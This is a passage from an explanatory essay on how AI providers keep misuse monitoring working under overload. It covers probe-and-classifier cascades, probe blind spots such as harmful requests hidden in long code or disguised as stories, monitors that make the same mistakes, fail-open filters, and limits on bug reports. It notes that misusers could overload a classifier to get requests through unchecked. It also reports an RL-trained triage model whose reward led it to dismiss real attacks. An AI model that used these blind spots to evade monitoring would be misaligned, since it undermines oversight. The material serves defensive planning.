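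A provider might also train its own model to sort alerts. Canale did this with a small open model, first by showing it labeled examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model earns points for good decisions. Closing a false positive earned 1 point and closing a real attack cost 1 point. Sending an attack to an analyst earned half a point, and sending a false positive earned nothing. If the chance that an alert is an attack is *p*, the average rewards are

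- for closing it, (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*
- for sending it to an analyst, 0.5*p*.

Closing an alert earns a higher expected reward whenever *p* is below 0.4, so the scheme rewards the model for dismissing an alert with a one-in-three chance of being an attack. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about types of attack missing from its training. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them across six training runs. Canale thinks the reward is the likely cause but could not test this directly.

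For closing to be the better choice only when *p* is below 1%, the penalty for closing an attack would have to be almost 100 times the reward for closing a false positive. Even that might not be enough, since a fivefold penalty gave mixed results, partly because of how the training method scales rewards. Showing the model the labeled examples a second time worked better and reduced wrongful closures of the unfamiliar attacks to 13%.

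Hostile text in the material that a model reads can make this kind of triage worse.

### Screening everything with a light probe

Filters run earlier in the process and have to check all the traffic. For every token it processes, a language model calculates thousands of numbers called internal activations. A filter called a linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The model calculates its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

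Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many. Anthropic found earlier that such probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the model they were protecting.

In a cascade like Anthropic's, where the first stage passes only suspicious exchanges to a costlier classifier, the average cost of checking an exchange is

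*c*₁ + *q* × *c*₂,

where *c*₁ is the cost of the first stage, *c*₂ the cost of the second, and *q* the share of exchanges that the first stage passes on. Let *c*₂ be 1. Before Anthropic used probes for this purpose, it tested a cascade whose first stage was a small classifier that cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average cost was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounted for 77% of it. With a probe, *c*₁ is close to zero and *q* was 5.5%, so the cost falls to 0.055, about an eighth of what it was. This matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

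Their paper compares four systems. The costs in the table are relative to Anthropic's previous classifiers, and the last column gives the number of serious weaknesses that hired attackers found.

| System | Computing cost | Weaknesses per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Previous classifiers, which check prompts and answers separately | 100% | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads the prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.9 |
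| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.5 |

The drop in compute is well established, and it fits the fall in total overhead from 23.7% to about 1% that Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. The evidence for the last improvement in security is that attackers found only one weakness in the final system, which could be luck.

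The saving lasts only as long as the probe passes on little traffic. Suppose a disease outbreak is in the news, and so many people ask about viruses that the probe flags a fifth of all exchanges. The larger classifier then has 3.6 times as much work, even if misuse hasn't increased. The provider can add machines or raise the probe's threshold, but a higher threshold permanently misses more harmful exchanges, because the larger classifier never checks what the probe doesn't flag. If the probe passes on 95% of harmful exchanges and the classifier flags 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. If a higher threshold means the probe passes on only 80%, the cascade catches 72%.

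Probes can also fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a simple probe trained on short prompts missed 14% of short requests for help with cyberattacks. It missed 99% of such requests when they came with hundreds of thousands of tokens of computer code, because averaging its score over the whole text diluted the harmful part. A probe that scored text by its most suspicious stretch missed only 3% of these, but it still missed 42% of attacks that another AI model had disguised as stories. If misusers share a new disguise during a surge, a cascade might therefore miss a large share of cases even with plenty of computing power.

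### A probe for hacking requests

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a probe can work without a larger classifier behind it. The team built the probe at the AI company Reflection AI for its model Beam. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and, unlike a linear probe, keeps a running memory of the conversation, so each score also reflects what came before.

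The researchers tested the probe on 6,282 conversations in which AI agents did computer work, some of it harmful. They split each conversation into single requests, actions and explanations, and another AI system judged which pieces were harmful. With a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, the probe caught 93% of the harmful pieces. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text, caught 73%.

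The gap almost disappears for whole conversations, where the probe flagged 94% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 flagged 93%. The probe's main advantage is therefore in finding the harmful moment, which matters more for stopping an agent halfway through a task than for deciding which accounts a person should review. The comparison somewhat favors the probe because, unlike Kimi K3, it was trained on labels made the same way as the test labels. On short, isolated requests, the general-purpose models did better when false alarms had to be rare.

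Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that had got past Beam's own defenses. The share of attack attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.3% to 0.6%. These attackers could not adapt to the probe, so real attackers would probably succeed more often.

The probe's threshold greatly affects how many alerts reviewers receive and how many misusers they catch. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions by real users. A stricter setting reduced this to 0.09%, but the probe then caught only 80% of harmful conversations in the main test instead of 94%. Suppose the example provider used the probe on its million daily accounts, with the same results. The stricter setting would produce about 980 alerts, and the reviewers would read them all and catch 80 of 100 misusers. The 5% setting would produce about 5,700 alerts, more than the reviewers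 could read, and if they chose which to read at random, they would catch 20.

Running the probe takes some computing capacity. On a system with four processors and 64 simultaneous users, a probe that shared a processor with the model reduced Beam's output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor of its own cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but required a quarter more hardware.

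### Monitors that run short or err together

A monitor that runs on the same machines as the product can run short of computing power when the product is busiest. Suppose a provider has 1,000 units of computing power and normally uses 900 to answer requests and 50 to monitor them. If traffic rises by 10%, it needs 990 units for answers and 55 for monitoring, or 1,045 in total. If answers take priority, only ten units are left for monitoring, enough to check 18% of the traffic. If the provider answers only what it can also check, it can still handle 5% more traffic than usual, but it will get complaints from the users it turns away, which it wouldn't get for skipping checks.

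There seems to be no public record of this happening at an AI company, but some monitors are more exposed to it than others. *Exstill* describes how OpenAI sometimes runs its Safety Reasoner, a model that checks content against a policy, separately from the conversation so that users don't have to wait. A monitor like that can fall behind while the product runs normally. In Alfano and colleagues' setup, users receive each token only after the probe has scored it, so a shortage slows the product instead of the monitoring.

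Different monitors can also make the same mistakes. If two monitors each miss 10% of misusers and their mistakes are unrelated, ten of 1,000 misusers get past both. If the second monitor instead misses half of those the first one missed, 50 get past both. Monitors built from the same model family may well overlap in this way. Anthropic's probe works on Claude's activations, its larger classifier is a version of Claude, and the probe was trained on labels produced by another version of Claude. If those labels were wrong on some topic, the probe could have learned the same mistake.

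Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a separate classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers did. Pairing the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers, although all of them came from Anthropic. Using another company's model would not guarantee independence, since its developers may have trained it on similar examples. A provider can check for overlap by running both monitors on cases that people found some other way, such as through victim reports, and counting how many both missed.

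## Limiting what comes in and preparing for overload

A provider can try to receive fewer alerts instead of processing more of them. It can limit what people do with the product, which reduces misuse and the resulting alerts, or limit the reports that outsiders send.

### Limits on the product

The simplest limit is a cap on how many requests an account can make in a day. As a hypothetical example, suppose a fraud operation needs a million requests a day, the provider allows each account 1,000, and accounts sell for ten cents each. The operator then needs 1,000 accounts, which cost $100. If an identity check raised the price of a usable account to $20, they would cost $20,000. A cap therefore does little unless accounts are also hard to get. Moonshot's 5,380 fraudulent accounts suggest that a determined operator will work hard to get them.

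Lower request limits for new accounts give reviewers time to respond before much misuse occurs. If an alert waits two days and a new account can make only 50 requests a day, a misuser gets 100 requests before anyone looks, instead of the 2,000 possible at 1,000 a day. But the limits also delay honest customers with large projects, and a patient misuser can get around them by opening accounts months in advance.

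Identity checks verify who opened an account, but not who is using it. They would not have stopped the attacker who used a stolen access key for three weeks, or the chikungunya researchers who reached Claude through other companies' services. They also shut out honest people who lack suitable documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous.

Of the things that add alerts, a provider has most control over the launch of its own features. Suppose the example provider, which gets 1,080 alerts a day and can review 1,200, wants to let its model act on users' computers. In a trial, the classifier wrongly flags 0.3% of accounts with the feature each day, compared with 0.1% of other accounts. Every 10,000 accounts that get the feature would add 20 false positives a day, so the 120 spare reviews would cover 60,000 accounts, or 6% of users. A launch to everyone would add 2,000 alerts a day and cut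 the coverage ratio to 0.39, even if nobody misused the feature. Because a queue with no spare capacity is slow, the provider can launch to somewhat fewer than 6% of users and expand as it adds reviewers or improves the classifier.

### Reports that take no effort to write

The number of outside reports used to be limited by the time it took to write a convincing one. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists 50 kinds of communication for which AI has removed most of this effort, from job applications to fake tips on whistleblower lines.

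A study by Cui, Dias and Ye at Yale covers five million cover letters on the job site Freelancer.com. Applicants who used AI got 51% more callbacks, but the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the applicant got a callback fell by 51%, and employers paid more attention to past work. A well-fitted letter had been useful to employers partly because it was tedious to write. A detailed, well-written tip about an AI account may be useful for the same reason.

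Freedman (2026) argues in *Drowning in slop* that many government procedures also ration demand by being hard to use, often deliberately. British public bodies now receive more complaints, and longer ones, according to TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'*. These increases multiply, so if twice as many complaints arrive and each takes one and a half times as long to read, staff have three times as much work.

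### Asking for proof, reputation or money

Companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws, have had to find replacements for the lost effort. Their experience is the closest guide available to AI providers that receive misuse reports.

Requiring certain fields in each report is the mildest replacement. *Raising the bar*, from the software hosting company GitHub, requires a short summary, steps to reproduce the flaw and a working demonstration of what an attacker could do with it. GitHub welcomes reports made with AI as long as a person has checked them. An ineligible report may lower the sender's reputation score.

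The best fields are ones that the recipient can check much faster than a sender can fake. Apple hides markers called Target Flags in some of its software, and a researcher who captures one has shown that the attack works. Apple may ignore reports for 180 days from anyone who repeatedly sends invalid ones, but it still reads a report that comes with a captured flag or an equally clear demonstration. Without this exception, a penalty for past invalid reports could block someone's one important finding.

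Amazon's million retracted reports lacked even a file or fingerprint that NCMEC could check. For AI misuse, the equivalent might be a conversation's identifier or the exact text of an answer, which software could match against stored traffic in seconds. But a fraud victim may have only a suspicious email and not know which model wrote it, so a provider that required an identifier would lose some of its most useful reports.

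A reporter's reputation helps the recipient decide which reports to read first, but newcomers have none. HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other companies, uses researchers' records to direct reports to suitable reviewers and searches the same data for promising new researchers.

Money is a more direct filter. Cohen, in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, proposes a deposit of about $100, which the recipient would return for any earnest report, even a mistaken one. Suppose a valid report earns $5,000 and the sender loses the deposit otherwise. A report with a 1% chance of being valid has an expected return of

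0.01 × $5,000 − 0.99 × $100 = −$49,

so it is no longer worth sending. The break-even point is a chance of about 2%. A researcher who is 60% sure of a flaw would still expect to make $2,960.

Cohen concedes that swindlers could set up fake programs to collect deposits. The Ethereum cryptocurrency project avoids this with a form that accepts a report only after the sender has destroyed a sum of cryptocurrency in a "burn" transaction, so the project gains nothing from rejecting reports. The sender can't get a refund, so an honest mistake costs more than under Cohen's plan.

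Deposits suit reports that earn a reward. Someone who reports a scam to an AI company usually gets nothing for it, and might well not bother if reporting required a $100 deposit.

Penalties and caps affect a sender's future reports. arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers shared before peer review), bans authors for a year if a paper contains clear signs of unchecked AI text, such as invented references. After the ban, a reputable venue has to accept their papers before arXiv will, according to FlowingData (2026). Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* that arXiv has since also capped how many papers a person can submit. A cap takes no judgment to apply, but it restricts careful and careless authors alike.

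### Do limits turn away real findings?

Casey Ellis, who helped build the review queues at the bounty company Bugcrowd, thinks limits on incoming reports fix the wrong part of the process. In *Needle problem?*, Ellis (2026) accepts them as a temporary measure but calls them "a bandaid at best" in the long run. Once someone has found a flaw, the danger exists whether or not the recipient has time to read the report. A false report takes up an hour of the reviewer's time, but turning away a real one leaves the flaw open, discourages the finder from reporting again, and leaves the flaw for someone else to find, who may prefer to exploit it. Ellis would rather teach researchers to check their findings and give them better tools.

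In June 2026, Apple introduced a cap on security bug reports and a 30-day cooling-off period, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. The Italian startup Bynario then used ChatGPT to find more than 50 bugs in Apple's Mac software within three weeks. One could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac, but Bynario could not submit it because it had reached its limit after five reports that year, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). Apple lets researchers ask for a higher limit, and it has since contacted Bynario and started to review its reports, though this seems to have taken press attention.

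Overloaded recipients reply that without limits they miss real findings anyway. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through the bounty program for its open-source software. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. Google pointed researchers to other programs and promised an update in early 2027, but did not commit to reopening the program.

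Who is right depends largely on the numbers. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive each week, 100 of them real, and reviewers have time for 400. If they choose at random, they find about 40 real flaws. A filter that stops 70% of the false reports and 20% of the real ones leaves 350. The reviewers can read all of these, so they find 80 real flaws, twice as many as before, even though the filter rejected 20. But if they had time for all 1,000 reports, they would find 100 real flaws without the filter and only 80 with it.

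The filter also helps less when most reports are good. With the mix that Microsoft now receives, 760 of the 1,000 reports would be real. Reviewers would find 304 of them without the filter and about 358 with it. That gain is small given that the filter would turn away 152 real reports, and each rejection may do the further harm that Ellis describes.

*The pressure* (2026) describes how the volunteers who maintain curl, free software for transferring data, went from complaining about worthless AI reports to receiving a flood of good ones around March 2026. Deposits and required fields do little to reduce that kind of load. The team instead refused all vulnerability reports throughout July.

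curl's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) judges the month a great success for the team, who rested and caught up on neglected work. No emergency came up and no customer complained. The post is candid that nobody yet knows whether attackers gained from the pause, and that the delayed reports might all arrive at once in August, with more duplicates than usual. A month without known incidents is weak evidence of safety, since the people most likely to tell the team about a serious flaw had nowhere to report it.

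HackerOne has tried a middle course, described in *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026). From April to June, it tightened its rules and sent the most critical reports to reviewers first. From July to September, it began requiring identity verification for paid programs but left unpaid reporting open to everyone. It also added reviewers and, in stages, let AI agents close clear spam and duplicates, but only once they had proved more accurate than its existing baseline. A closed report goes back to a person if the sender comments on it.

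The surge continued despite the identity checks, and the third quarter was HackerOne's busiest ever, with 130% more reports than a year earlier. But in October the company processed about 2.4 times as many reports as a year before and validated 92% of new critical ones within 24 hours. These are the company's own figures, and they don't include how many real flaws the agents closed by mistake. They suggest that most of the improvement came from handling more reports, as Ellis recommends, although the checks may have kept the surge from growing larger.

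### How fear of penalties produces too many reports

Organizations that are legally required to report may send too many reports because they fear the penalty for sending too few. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models this for banks' reports of suspicious transactions. The government fines a bank for failing to report a transaction that is later proved to be money laundering, but does not fine it for a needless report.

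Let *p* be the chance that a transaction is money laundering, *i* the chance that investigators would discover this without a report, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of filing. The bank gains by filing whenever

*p* × *i* × *F* > *c*.

Suppose a transaction looks innocent and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being money laundering. If investigators would discover 10% of such cases and a report costs $50, the bank files a report once the fine for failing to report laundering exceeds $5 million. Above that level, it reports innocent-looking and suspicious transactions alike, so its reports no longer help anyone choose what to investigate.

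The cost of filing a report matters as much as the fine. If AI cuts that cost from $50 to $5, a fine of $500,000 is enough to make the bank report everything. Takáts warned in 2006 that new technology could have this effect.

The American figures from the period fit the model. Total fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Banks' reports grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, but prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. Prosecutions may also have declined because prosecutors turned to other crimes.

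However, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found that Italian banks filed more reports after an inspection, and that the increase was not limited to poor ones. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which banks need some threat of punishment to look for laundering, and prosecutions fall only when fines are higher than needed to make them look. The Italian banks may have been reporting too little before the inspections.

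Takáts suggests lower fines, a penalty-free period for banks with a good record, and a fee for each report. The government could pay the fees back to the industry as a whole. AI providers have a similar incentive to over-report if the law punishes missed or late incident reports but not needless ones. A fee for reporting child abuse material would be hard to defend. NCMEC or a regulator could instead publish the precision of each company's reports, which would embarrass companies that report carelessly without discouraging careful reporting.

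### When a safety check is late or unavailable

During an overload, a classifier may respond too slowly or not at all. The provider can then let the request through unchecked, hold it until the classifier is working again, or refuse it.

In its documentation for Azure OpenAI, a service that gives businesses access to OpenAI's models, Microsoft has told customers that requests still complete without filtering if the content filter is down or too slow. The response includes an error message to notify the customer. A monitor that runs separately from the conversation, as OpenAI's Safety Reasoner sometimes does, implies the same choice to let requests through when monitoring fails or falls behind.

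Whether to refuse every request when a classifier fails depends on the type of harm it guards against. Suppose a classifier fails for half an hour, during which 20,000 requests arrive, two of them misuse. If each refusal causes an honest user ten cents' worth of trouble, refusing everything costs about $2,000. That is worthwhile only if each misusing request would do more than $1,000 of harm. Most spam does much less harm than that, while real help with a weapon of mass destruction would do far more.

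| Type of request | Cost of letting it through | Cost of refusing or holding it | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed help in areas relevant to mass-casualty weapons | Possibly catastrophic and irreversible | Some researchers lose time | Refuse |
| Agent actions that are hard to undo, such as payments | Immediate loss | The task finishes late | Hold |
| Text that could serve spam or fraud | Usually small per request | Very many honest users lose service | Let through, check later |
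| Conversations with people in distress | A harmful answer | The person gets no help | Give a prepared safe reply with crisis contacts |

Checking later is possible only if the provider stores the conversation, so it does not work for customers with zero-data-retention contracts.

The provider also needs a way to tell these requests apart while the classifier is down, such as the product feature, the account's history or a simpler filter. In a cascade like Anthropic's, for example, the probe might still work when the larger classifier fails. The provider could refuse the roughly 5.5% of exchanges that the probe flags and answer the rest.

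If a provider lets requests through unchecked whenever its misuse classifier is overloaded, misusers have a reason to overload it. If the provider refuses all requests instead, anyone who can overload the classifier can shut the product down for all users. Limiting each account's share of the classifier's time makes both attacks harder.

### What hospitals plan for

Hospital planners divide the resources they need for a surge into staff, supplies, space and systems. A shortage of one can make the others useless. In spring 2020, Britain's National Health Service built a temporary hospital in London with room for about 4,000 beds. It treated only around 50 patients in the first wave, partly because other hospitals had expanded and partly because it was short of nurses.

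For misuse monitoring, the staff are the reviewers, and the supplies are computing power and stored data. Space is room in the queue and enough accounts on the review software, and systems are the rules about who is in charge. A provider that borrows 20 engineers for its review team gains little if they don't have permission to read flagged conversations.

American hospital plans also distinguish three levels of care. In conventional care, the hospital works as usual. In contingency care, it uses different rooms or staff, but patients get roughly equivalent treatment. In crisis care, it can no longer maintain the usual standard. Someone has to declare that standards have fallen, so that staff don't lower them gradually without saying so. Review teams could likewise require someone to declare when they are closing alerts on weaker evidence than usual.

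### A surge plan

The plan below is for the example provider. Its trigger thresholds are starting points, and a provider should set its own from past data. Reaching either trigger is enough to move up a level.

| Level | Trigger | What changes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Coverage ratio of at least 1 | Usual rules | Shift leader |
| Stretched | Ratio below 1 for a day, or a severe alert unread for four hours | Trained staff from other teams help; risky launches stop | Shift leader |
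| Surge | Ratio below 0.8 for two days, or a backlog of 2,400 | A language model sorts the queue; new accounts get lower limits; unproven reporters get a cap, with exceptions for strong evidence | Head of review |
| Overload | Ratio below 0.5 for a day, or a backlog of 6,000 | Reviewers shed the lowest-ranked alerts; risky features shrink or close; police and NCMEC hear that referrals may be late | Senior executive responsible for safety |

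If misuse rose tenfold, the provider would receive 1,800 alerts a day and the ratio would be 0.67. The provider would be stretched after one day and reach the surge level after two. If the new measures had no effect, the backlog would reach 6,000 on the tenth day and trigger the overload level. If ordinary use rose tenfold instead, the ratio would be 0.12 and the provider would reach the overload level after one day.

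Before changing anything, the shift leader should find out what caused the rise. If an engineer lowered the classifier's threshold that morning, restoring it may be enough. The coverage ratio should also count alerts at the threshold in force before the surge. Otherwise, a manager could officially end the emergency just by flagging less.

Anyone on duty at night should be able to move the plan up one level without waiting for an executive, who can reverse the decision in the morning. Moving it down should require approval from someone who is not responsible for the product's growth, because the limits reduce sales while missed misuse goes unseen.

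For every change of level, the log should record the time, the figures behind the decision and the name of the person who made it. It should also list the old and new thresholds, the alerts that reviewers dropped, the requests that went through unchecked and the reports that the provider turned away. Without the last two, nobody can later estimate what the emergency rules missed.

Each temporary limit needs an expiry date, after which it lapses unless someone renews it and gives a reason. This answers part of Ellis's objection, because a stopgap then can't become permanent by default. Curl's closure had a fixed end date, but Google's had none when it began.

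Normal rules can return one level at a time, once the ratio has stayed at 1.05 or more for a week and the backlog is below 1,200. These conditions are stricter than the original trigger so that the plan doesn't switch back and forth on a borderline day. After a ten-day misuse surge, the provider would need 40 days at normal staffing to bring the backlog below 1,200. It should also lift limits on outside reports gradually, because reporters may have been saving up reports.

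### Rehearsing with old traffic

A provider can test the plan by copying a past week's traffic to a separate system and replaying it at two, five and ten times the normal volume. The separate system must not be able to trigger real bans or referrals. A replay like this could have exposed the file limit that caused England to lose COVID-19 test results.

Replaying all recorded traffic at ten times the speed tests only a surge in which misuse and ordinary use grow together. To simulate a surge in misuse alone, engineers have to multiply only the known misuse cases. They should also vary the copies, because software that groups duplicates will otherwise merge ten identical campaigns into one file, making the system look better prepared than it is.

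A rehearsal with old traffic also can't show how operators would react to a lower limit, and some may open more accounts to get around it. The rehearsal can show whether the limits take effect and how much work they save, but it will probably overstate how much misuse they prevent. It leaves out customers whose conversations the provider never stored.

The reviewers need to take part for at least one shift, with planted test cases among the replayed alerts. At ten times the normal volume, an alert arrives every eight seconds. The provider can count how many planted cases the team still catches at that pace, and check whether a language model that sorts the queue puts them near the top. During the same shift, engineers can switch off the test system's classifier without warning and check that the system refuses, holds or answers each type of request as planned. The provider should also run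 part of the exercise at night to check whether the person who has to approve the overload level answers the phone.
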